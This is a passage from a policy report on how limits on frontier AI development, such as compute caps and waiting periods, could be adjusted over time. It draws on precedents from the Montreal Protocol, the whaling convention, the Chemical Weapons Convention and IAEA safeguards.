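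An adjustable deployment limit would require the regulator to measure the computing power available and each model's efficiency and speed. The regulator would also have to distinguish between models, because a million copies of a weak chatbot are less worrying than a million copies of the best available AI researcher. And it would need to know who was using the copies. Dean and Larsen's log would contain much of this, including the model, user, tokens and chip-hours for each job.

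AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests limiting how long AI agents may run at a time. After an incident, for example, a regulator could cut the limit from eight hours to four. A time limit would be easier to check than a limit on the number of copies, but a developer could get around it by having one agent continue another's work.

### Triggers and waiting periods

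A cap on research has downsides even if AI turns out not to speed up research very much. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, therefore proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

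Under such a rule, companies could continue their current research until there was evidence of danger, and the government would already have agreed on a response. But the government would have to detect the danger in time, and incentives might be too weak for a company that expected to win a race. Requiring companies to reallocate a published percentage of their compute would be easier to enforce. The disclosures could show whether a company had moved its compute.

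In his November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development but argues that companies should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced models.

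The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI. To control the overall pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. An agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, would set the thresholds, and he gives no values for them in his essay.

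A waiting period is easy to adjust because it is a number of days. With a log like Dean and Larsen's, an auditor could search for research jobs that used the new model during its first 60 days. If the agency extended the wait to 90 days, the auditor would change the dates in the search. Lifland points out that the auditor would also have to rule out hidden chips and make sure nobody was using the public version for research and sending the results back to the company. Amodei's plan therefore depends on reliable compute records even though it doesn't include a compute cap.

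Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The real delay would probably be shorter either way, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

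The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer lag, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In its modelling, this rule allows faster progress at first than minimum compute shares would, but slows it more once models become highly capable. The group thinks extra time is most useful at that later stage, though the result depends heavily on how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

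### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, because it is less likely to do something unwanted, but also makes it a better product. A company under a strict cap on capabilities research would have an incentive to call this work safety research.

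They reply that the exact boundary doesn't matter much if work outside the capabilities category can't do much to improve capabilities, so their category includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. The disadvantage is that useful safety research then competes with product development for the same small allowance, and a company might cut the safety research first.

A publication rule could reduce the need for fine distinctions between safety research and other research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to publish the code and results from the compute they reserve for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might also keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make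 the research less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies misused all of it, and raising it to perhaps 25 percent if the rule works.

The power to change what counts toward a cap matters almost as much as the power to change the cap itself. If a regulator reclassifies work that uses 5 percent of a company's compute as safety research, which the cap doesn't count, a 20 percent cap allows as much as a 25 percent cap did before. A law that requires a public decision to raise the cap should also require one for this kind of reclassification.

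### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree on a cap without waiting for a law, but the agreement might break antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would use no more than 20 percent of its compute on capabilities, their customers might wait longer for better products.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow dangerous research has a better public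 purpose, but it would also restrict competition over technology.

Companies can reduce antitrust risk by acting separately. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, doesn't depend on a promise from OpenAI. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's rival plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role. That plan therefore seems more exposed to an antitrust challenge, and each change to the standards could require another agreement between competitors.

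If Congress let an agency set the cap, companies would be complying with the law, and the agency could change the cap without the companies negotiating a new deal. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for certain safety agreements. Publishing detailed figures every two weeks would show each company how much its rivals were investing in research, so the auditor could see exact figures while the public saw rounded ones.

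### The American lead over China

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, WPXI reports. If a 90-day wait for a new model delayed its successor by the full 90 days, that single wait would use up a quarter to half of the lead. Several waits could eliminate it if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. President Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules.

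Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with tighter export controls. According to InfoCom, he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop Chinese users from accessing foreign data centres remotely. He believes this would keep American companies far enough ahead to be more careful. It might, but the controls would have to slow China by about as much as the waiting periods slowed the United States.

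The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is a better argument for limiting research than for delaying training runs, since a company could keep inventing algorithms during a delay, and those could still be stolen. How much China would slow depends on how much its progress relies on American work.

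The group's proposal for a maximum level of risk allows for this uncertainty. The US government would start with the level it could achieve alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. A research cap could work the same way. For example, Congress could authorise an agency to lower the cap from 20 to 10 percent once China accepted a comparable limit, and to restore 20 percent if China withdrew.

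## How have environmental treaties tightened limits by vote?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten its limits by a joint decision that binds every party without new ratification. The parties used this power to turn a planned 50 percent cut in the main chemicals into a complete phase-out. The 1946 whaling convention also lets its members change limits by a vote, but a member that objects in time is exempt. In 1982 the members voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero. Four whaling countries objected, and Japan left the convention in 2019.

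### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. The 1987 Montreal Protocol first capped each developed country's yearly consumption of CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) at its 1986 level. The cap was to fall to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries had extra time to comply.

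Under the original version of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, the 50 percent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Paragraph 9 of the current version of UNEP's *Article 2* also lets the parties adjust the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already in the treaty, and the scores for how much damage each chemical does. A new score can change how much of a chemical a country may use, even if the country's overall limit stays the same. Suppose a country may consume 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by their damage to ozone. If a chemical's score is 0.05, the country can use 20,000 tonnes of it. If the score is raised to 0.06, it can use only about 16,700. Changing Dean and Larsen's ratios for converting newer chips into H100-hours would have the same effect on a compute cap.

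The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus at the meeting. If they can't, they may vote, and the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later. Parties that voted against it cannot opt out.

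If 150 developing countries and 40 developed ones voted, a proposal would need 127 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Neither group could therefore impose a limit on the other by itself.

The 1987 rule instead required two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest consumers a collective veto. The text published by UNEP shows that the parties replaced this rule with the separate majorities in 1990, but they had to amend the treaty to do so. A compute treaty that weighted votes by the number of chips each country held would probably let one or two countries block any change.

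The parties appear never to have needed a vote to adopt an adjustment. But a reluctant government has a reason to bargain, because it could be outvoted.

### From reports to a stricter schedule

Article 7 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires each party to report its production, imports and exports of the listed chemicals every year. Under Article 6, the parties review the limits at least every four years with the help of separate expert panels on atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and the available technology and its cost. Any adjustment to the limits must be based on these assessments.

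The 2007 decision on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) shows how this works. HCFCs do less damage than CFCs, and manufacturers had adopted them as a temporary replacement. In October 2006 the science panel reported that the chlorine harming the ozone layer at middle latitudes would not return to its pre-1980 level until 2049, five years later than previously estimated, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009). One reason was higher expected emissions of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The panel also calculated that cutting HCFCs could help more than cutting any other group of ozone-depleting chemicals.

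Production in developing countries was growing, partly because of another treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a powerful greenhouse gas as waste, and the protocol let them earn carbon credits by destroying it, so they could sell more credits if they made more HCFC-22. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which follows environmental negotiations, names this perverse incentive as a cause of the 2007 decision (IISD (2008)).

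EPA (2007) reported before the meeting that nine governments had submitted six proposals. The United States sent its own in March 2007, and the parties met in Montreal from 17 to 21 September. IISD's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) describes a week of bargaining over money and baselines. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, and China pointed to a lack of alternative technology. The United States wanted to base developing countries' limits on their consumption in 2008 and 2009, while many of those countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later. On the Friday evening, the parties agreed to use 2009 and 2010 in exchange for larger cuts.

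For developed countries, the agreement raised the cut due in 2010 from 65 to 75 percent of their baseline and did not change the later cuts in consumption. It changed the schedule for developing countries much more. The table applies the schedules in EPA's notice and UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* to an imaginary country that used 1,000 tonnes in 2007 and whose use would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year.

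| Year | Old limit | New limit | Tonnes allowed, old | Tonnes allowed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | Average of 2009 and 2010 | No limit | 1,270 |
| 2015 | None | 10 percent below that average | No limit | 1,143 |
| 2020 | Level of 2015 | 35 percent below | 2,144 | 826 |
| 2025 | Level of 2015 | 67.5 percent below | 2,144 | 413 |
| 2030 | Level of 2015 | 97.5 percent below, averaged over ten years | 2,144 | 32 |
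| 2040 | Zero | Zero | 0 | 0 |

Both schedules end all use on the same date, but the new one removes most of the consumption in the years before then. The small allowance after 2030 is only for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners.

Because the baseline was still in the future when it was chosen, a country could get a higher limit in every later year until the phase-out ended by increasing its use in 2009 and 2010. In the example, moving the baseline back by one year would have lowered each later limit by about 9 percent. A compute cap that allowed each country a percentage of the chips it held in some future year would likewise reward the countries that bought the most chips before then.

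The new schedule bound the parties from 14 May 2008, about 14 months after the American proposal. Nearly eight of those months came after the decision, because the six-month wait begins only with the official notice. The December 1995 adjustments also took eight months to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Fourteen months is quick for a treaty with 191 parties. But if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be about five times as large after 14 months, so a compute treaty would need a faster procedure or limits that anticipate the growth.

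Adjustments can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the parties adopted one that added servicing existing fire-protection equipment and making rocket engines to the list of small uses of HCFCs permitted after 2020. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, reproduces the decision.

These limits rely on governments' reports, some of which are late or wrong. In 2007 negotiators disagreed about the accuracy of the existing HCFC figures, and their decision included help for developing countries to survey their own use. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists found that the level of one CFC was falling too slowly to match countries' reports of almost no production, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure the world's total training compute.

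### New chemicals and the Kigali Amendment

The parties have to adopt an amendment, rather than an adjustment, to bring a new chemical under the treaty. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties both adjusted and amended the Montreal Protocol at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment required developed countries to cut CFC consumption to 50 percent of the 1986 level in 1995, 15 percent in 1997 and zero in 2000. It took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a US agency's copy of the text. The amendment covered ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, but it did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. In November 1992 the parties adjusted the CFC schedule again, moving the phase-out forward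 to 1996.

Ratification can take much longer. IISD reports that by September 2007, 186 of the 191 parties had ratified the London Amendment, but only 132 had ratified the Beijing Amendment of 1999. Thirteen parties had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which first limited HCFCs. The 2007 adjustment presumably did not affect those thirteen, since they had never accepted the schedule it sped up.

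The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted in place of CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The amendment entered into force in 2019, but the United States ratified it only in 2022, after a Senate vote. It measures each country's HFC use in carbon dioxide equivalents and, according to the copy on the Austrian Parliament's website, also lets the parties adjust the warming scores used to calculate those totals. Once a country has ratified Kigali, the others can therefore tighten its HFC limits through the faster procedure.

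Similarly, a compute treaty that covers only training runs would need an amendment to limit deployment capacity. Its drafters could avoid this by including a deployment limit from the start, even one too high to affect anyone, which the parties could later lower by adjustment.

### A faster schedule in American law

A treaty limit binds a government, which still has to make companies obey it. In the United States, Congress prepared for this in 1990 by adding section 606 to the Clean Air Act. The section, as it appears in the U.S. Code, requires the head of the EPA to issue a stricter phase-out schedule if any one of three conditions is met:

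- scientific evidence suggests that a stricter schedule may be necessary;
- substitutes make a stricter schedule practicable;
- a change to the Montreal Protocol requires faster cuts than the statute does.

The agency must first publish its proposal and take comments, but Congress doesn't have to vote. Anyone may also petition for a stricter schedule. The agency has 180 days to answer, and if it agrees, it must finish the regulation within a year.

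After the 2007 decision, the EPA concluded that all three conditions were met. The US baseline for HCFC consumption was 15,240 tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone. The old schedule would have allowed 5,334 tonnes in 2010, and the new one allowed 3,810. The agency published its final rule on 15 December 2009, two weeks before the limit took effect.

That was late, but the delay didn't put the limit at risk, because the earlier regulations allowed companies to make or import HCFC-22 only until the end of 2009. Without a new rule, they would have had to stop completely, so they had a reason to want it on time. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a late decision would have left the old threshold in force.

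The EPA can use Section 606 to set stricter limits than the statute's, but not looser ones, even if the parties loosen the treaty's schedule. In 2011 Congress itself had to pass an exception for HCFCs in certain fire extinguishers.

Without section 606, a treaty decision might have had little force in the United States. In 2006 a US appeals court held that another kind of decision by the treaty's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. A compute statute could include a similar clause requiring the Department of Commerce to adopt any lower limit agreed under a treaty the United States had joined.

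### Catch limits for whales

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) sets catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes in an annex called the Schedule. A commission with one member from each government can change the Schedule if three-quarters of those voting agree, not counting abstentions. Changes must have a scientific basis and take account of the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

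The first Schedule let factory ships catch 16,000 "blue-whale units" in the Antarctic each season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Governments had to report their catch within two days of the end of each week. The commission used the reports to predict the date when the total would reach the limit, announced it at least two weeks ahead, and ended the season that day.

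Few treaties connect reports to a limit so directly, but the method had serious flaws. The quota counted one blue whale the same as six sei whales, which gave crews an incentive to hunt the largest species, however rare they were. Each ship's inspectors also worked for the ship's own government. Soviet fleets took advantage of this and killed well over 100,000 whales that never appeared in official reports.

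Changes to the Schedule take effect by tacit acceptance, and each government has 90 days to object. If one does, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether to object too. They get the extra time because, if one country keeps hunting, its competitors would give up their share of the catch and the whales might be no safer.

In 1964, Japan was the first to object to the International Whaling Commission's change to paragraph 6(3) of the Schedule. Norway followed in December, according to a notice in the US compendium of the Marine Mammal Commission (1964). A letter in the Marine Mammal Commission's collection shows that the Soviet Union also objected and later withdrew its objection. According to the letter, what seems to be the same change closed the last area where ships could hunt blue whales. By objecting, the three governments with the largest stake in Antarctic whaling exempted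 themselves from protecting the most depleted species.

### The moratorium and Japan's withdrawal

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Its supporters presented it as a pause, and the commission promised to assess the effects and consider new limits by 1990.

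Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the zero limit did not bind them. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, as the convention allowed.

Japan could also use Article VIII, which lets any government permit its citizens to kill whales for scientific research and choose the number itself. Japan issued such permits for decades and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic permits at the time were not for scientific research. Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

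The pause became permanent partly because ending the moratorium, like starting it, takes a three-quarters vote, so its supporters need only a little over a quarter of the votes to keep it. In 1994 the commission accepted a formula, developed by its scientists, for calculating safe catch limits from population estimates and past catches, but it has never used the formula to set a commercial limit.

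In September 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. On 26 December it announced that it would leave the convention, under which a government that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June. The International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) includes other amendments that took effect on 29 December, so the commission was still changing the Schedule in the usual way. Leaving freed Japan from the zero limit, and its ships began commercial hunting in Japanese waters on 1 July 2019. But Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where it could no longer rely on the convention's research exemption and where foreign governments had opposed its hunt most strongly.

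### Why governments accepted the ozone limits

Makers of CFCs could earn money from the replacements. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, which welcomes the 2007 decision, reports that the first limits created a market for substitutes and that many businesses complied at no cost or at a profit. The EPA's figures for HCFCs are consistent with this. About half the refrigerant in existing American food shops in 2009 was HCFC-22, but only 5 percent of the refrigeration systems installed that year used it. The limit sped up a change that was already happening. Whaling companies had no such replacement for their main product, and their factory ships were of little use for anything else.

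The availability of substitutes did less to persuade developing countries, which said in 2007 that they lacked the technology and the money. The other parties offered to pay. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund had covered the extra costs of compliance in developing countries, and it had received pledges of more than $2 billion by the Montreal meeting. Brazil and Argentina insisted on legally linking the money to the faster schedule, and the final decision promised enough funding to meet all agreed extra costs. The whaling commission, by contrast, had no fund to compensate crews or retire ships.

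The separate majorities under the Montreal Protocol also meant that countries with little to lose could not tighten limits alone. Any government can join the whaling convention by sending a written notice, whether or not its citizens hunt whales, and most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had little or no commercial whaling left. A compute treaty could have the same problem if 100 countries without frontier developers could vote to halve the limit for the few that have them. Those few might refuse to join, or might leave after the first vote.

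Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol discourages countries from leaving by requiring parties to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 1997 the parties extended this approach by agreeing to ban trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with countries that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. A country without its own factories could therefore lose its supply by staying out. The whaling convention contains no trade penalties. The United States put some similar pressure on whaling countries through fishing rights, but this depended on one government's willingness to apply it. Export controls on AI chips could give a compute treaty similar leverage, at least over countries that can't make their own chips.

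The whaling moratorium doesn't bind everyone, but without the right to object, Norway might have left the convention in 1982, or enough governments might have voted against the moratorium to defeat it. The right to object kept Norway inside the convention, where it still has a duty to share data about its catch. For a reporting threshold, a similar right would be a reasonable concession to get wide membership, because one country's refusal to report doesn't make the other countries' reports useless. The right would be riskier for a compute limit, because the one country that opts out could be the one that builds the dangerous model, and its rivals would then have a strong reason to opt out too, as Norway did after Japan in 1964.

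The two decisions also differed in how much they changed what governments had originally agreed to. Governments that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew from its preamble that the "ultimate objective" was to eliminate the chemicals, so a faster schedule served a goal they had already accepted. In the preamble of the whaling convention, the stated aim is to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Japan could therefore argue that a permanent limit of zero defeated the purpose of the treaty it had joined.

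Supporters of the moratorium can fairly reply that the same preamble refers to protecting whales for future generations, and that zero is as valid a catch limit as any other when stocks have collapsed. That argument is strong for blue whales but weaker for minke whales, which were still numerous in some areas. It also weakens the longer the limit stays at zero for every species regardless of its numbers.

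A compute treaty could reduce this kind of dispute by stating how far a vote may tighten its limits. For example, governments that accept a limit of 10^26 FLOP might allow a vote to lower it to any number above 10^25, and require an amendment for anything lower. When they ratified the treaty, they would know how strict it could become without their consent.

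## How do chemical and nuclear inspection regimes update their lists and quantities?

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members add a chemical to its lists by a procedure that binds all of them without ratification. A member that objects can force a vote but can't exempt itself from the result, whereas the whaling convention let Norway and Japan do so. Members first used this procedure to change the lists in 2019, after an assassination attempt with an unlisted nerve agent, and the change took almost 20 months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a simpler power to update some of its lists, but it had never used that power by 2023. It has kept the main quantities it uses to plan inspections unchanged since 1980. When it wanted governments to report new nuclear plants sooner, it needed each government's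 agreement, and Iran later withdrew its agreement.

### What the chemical lists decide

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. It bans any weapon that harms people or animals through the toxicity of a chemical, whether or not the chemical is on a list. The lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must check.

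Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these quantities, among others, for Schedule 1:

| Amount of Schedule 1 chemicals | Rule |
|---|---|
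| Less than 100 grams a year in one laboratory, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | No declaration or inspection |
| Between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year in one facility, for the same purposes | The government must approve and declare the facility and let inspectors in |
| More than 1 tonne in one country at any time | Forbidden |

The 100 grams is a reporting threshold, and the tonne is a limit. A government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins there. It must also forecast each facility's production before the year starts and report actual production after it ends, so inspectors can compare the two.

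The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban doesn't depend on its lists, so a missing chemical hampers inspectors but doesn't make a weapon legal. An AI law could likewise forbid companies to release a model of any size that gives serious help to somebody building a biological weapon, and use a compute threshold only to decide who reports. If the threshold were too high, the regulator would miss some reports, but releasing the dangerous model would still be illegal. A cap on compute has no such backup, because the cap alone determines whether a training run is legal.

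### Two ways to change the convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes an ordinary amendment very hard. At least a third of the members must support holding a special conference. There, a majority of all 193 members, or at least 97, must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every country that voted for it must then ratify it.

The article has an easier procedure for changes "of an administrative or technical nature" to the annexes, which contain the lists and the inspection rules. All changes to the lists of chemicals go through this procedure, so a member can propose adding a nerve agent without using the amendment route. The procedure can't be used to change the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice on another's territory, or parts of the rules on confidentiality. A government that accepted those intrusive inspections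 therefore knew that the others couldn't extend them by the easier route.

The procedure has six steps:

1. A member sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who promptly passes it to all the others.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, which has 41 members, recommends that the full membership adopt or reject it.
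4. Each member then has 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes the decision, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If anybody objects, all the members decide at their next yearly conference. They try for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote.
6. The Director-General notifies the members of the result. An approved change binds all of them 180 days later, unless the Council or the conference has chosen another period.

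Without an objection, the process should take about a year. An objection delays the decision until the next conference, but an objector that loses the vote there is still bound by the result. Binding objectors avoids the main weakness of the whaling convention, but it also makes joining riskier for a government.

The 100-gram threshold and the one-tonne limit are in the annex on verification, so members can change them this way only if the change is administrative or technical. The convention doesn't define either term. The Council examines whether a proposal qualifies, and if a member objects, the conference decides.

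Members have interpreted the wording fairly broadly. They had changed the annex on verification at least twice before the 2019 additions, although *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) calls those additions the first modification of the treaty. One of the earlier changes was a minor one to a notice period. Governments must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, which is awkward for hospitals and laboratories that need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical tests. Since March 2000, governments have been able to give notice of transfers of 5 milligrams or less at the time of the transfer (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, *Change to Section B of Part VI*).

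The other change let Libya convert a chemical weapons factory that it would otherwise have had to destroy. The convention allowed countries to convert such factories to peaceful use only until 29 April 2003, and Libya joined in 2004. In October of that year the Council recommended adding a paragraph to an annex to give late joiners their own deadline. The paragraph was in force by January 2005, and Libya could turn its factory over to making vaccines and medicines, as OPCW (2005) announced. OPCW (2004) stressed that the recommendation did not alter the convention's articles, but the annexes bind members as fully as the articles do, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains.

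Nobody seems to have minded the change, which probably made it easier to call it technical. Members of a compute treaty would be much more likely to argue over whether cutting a cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP was technical. The drafters could avoid this argument by specifying which numbers the easy procedure covers, as the convention does for its lists of chemicals.

### How Novichok agents joined the list

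On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Both Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same kind of poison. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied it.

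Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz report that these governments kept the agents out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. Using a Novichok to kill was already illegal in 2018, but no government had to declare a laboratory that made one.

OPCW experts visited Britain and confirmed that the poison was an unlisted chemical. The decision that later listed it, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), cited this finding. After an incident, a compute regulator might similarly support a change to its threshold by establishing that the model involved had been trained with less compute than the threshold.

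The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Their proposal went through these steps:

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The three countries submit it | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
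| 10 April 2019 | Russia objects | 176 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts it | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | It takes effect | 600 |

The Council made its recommendation on the last day allowed. According to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), it adopted the recommendation by consensus, but Russia disassociated itself, recording its disagreement without blocking the decision.

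Russia had submitted its own five-part proposal in November 2018. Two parts covered some of the same chemicals as the Western proposal. The third was a single additional Novichok, and the fourth consisted of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The OPCW's secretariat concluded that this last group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and in February 2019 the Council declined to recommend Russia's package. In *Statement by Nicola Stewart* (2019), the British representative told the Council that her government's experts had reached very similar conclusions to the secretariat's.

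In April Russia formally objected to the Western proposal. The Russian foreign ministry called it "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*). A member also objected to the Council's treatment of the Russian package, so both proposals went to the conference. Without that objection, the Russian package would have been rejected under the procedure.

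Russia then suggested merging the two proposals, but the three Western sponsors insisted that the conference consider them separately. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Russia dropped the fifth part in September after recognising that it would not gain enough support. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report, says that the adoption took a few seconds and one strike of the gavel, and that the delegates applauded.

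The right to object gave Russia some influence, but not a veto. Russia gained time and got the third and fourth parts of its package onto the list, but it could not stop the Western proposal because the other members could have outvoted it. The secretariat's evaluation also made a compromise easier by identifying which part of the package was the problem. If Russia had been able to opt out, it would have had less reason to negotiate, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, might have been the only country without a duty to declare the chemicals.

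Without Russia's objection, the Western proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. At the compute growth rate used above, the largest training runs would become almost ten times as large in 600 days.

### Work already under way

The change took effect for all members on the same day, and none of them had to ratify it. They did have to review their own laws, and the US Department of Commerce had asked companies in August 2019 how the additions would affect them. (The US Senate had also attached a condition to its consent in 1997 that requires the president to inform Congress about proposed additions.)

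The convention sets a deadline for declaring a new laboratory, but has no rule for an existing one whose work becomes declarable because the list has changed. The secretariat based its answer on the closest existing rules. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave governments until 2 October 2020, when their forecasts for 2021 were due, to declare such laboratories. A declared laboratory already working with the newly listed chemicals didn't have to stop for the usual 180-day notice period. If inspectors found such work before the first yearly report was due, they would note it for future monitoring, without legal consequences for the government.

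Lowering a compute threshold would raise the same problem. Suppose a reporting threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP on 1 July, while a developer is halfway through a run of 5 × 10^25. The regulator can ask for a notice within a few weeks and let the run continue. If the threshold were instead a limit on compute, the regulator would have to either allow a run that the new limit forbids or stop it and waste the money already spent. A treaty should settle how to treat runs already under way before anybody changes the number, because a secretariat has much less freedom to improvise when the threshold triggers a ban.

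The delay before a change takes effect also gives people time to avoid it. Governments don't have to declare laboratories they dismantled before June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed the Novichoks. Developers could similarly rush to finish large runs before a lower compute threshold applied. A regulator could reduce this incentive by also requiring reports on runs completed in the year before the change.

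### The IAEA's unused power

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it is missing. Iraq had such an agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared activities. It could do some of this under the existing agreements but needed new legal authority for the rest. In May 1997 its 35-country Board of Governors approved the text of an Additional Protocol that each country could choose to accept.

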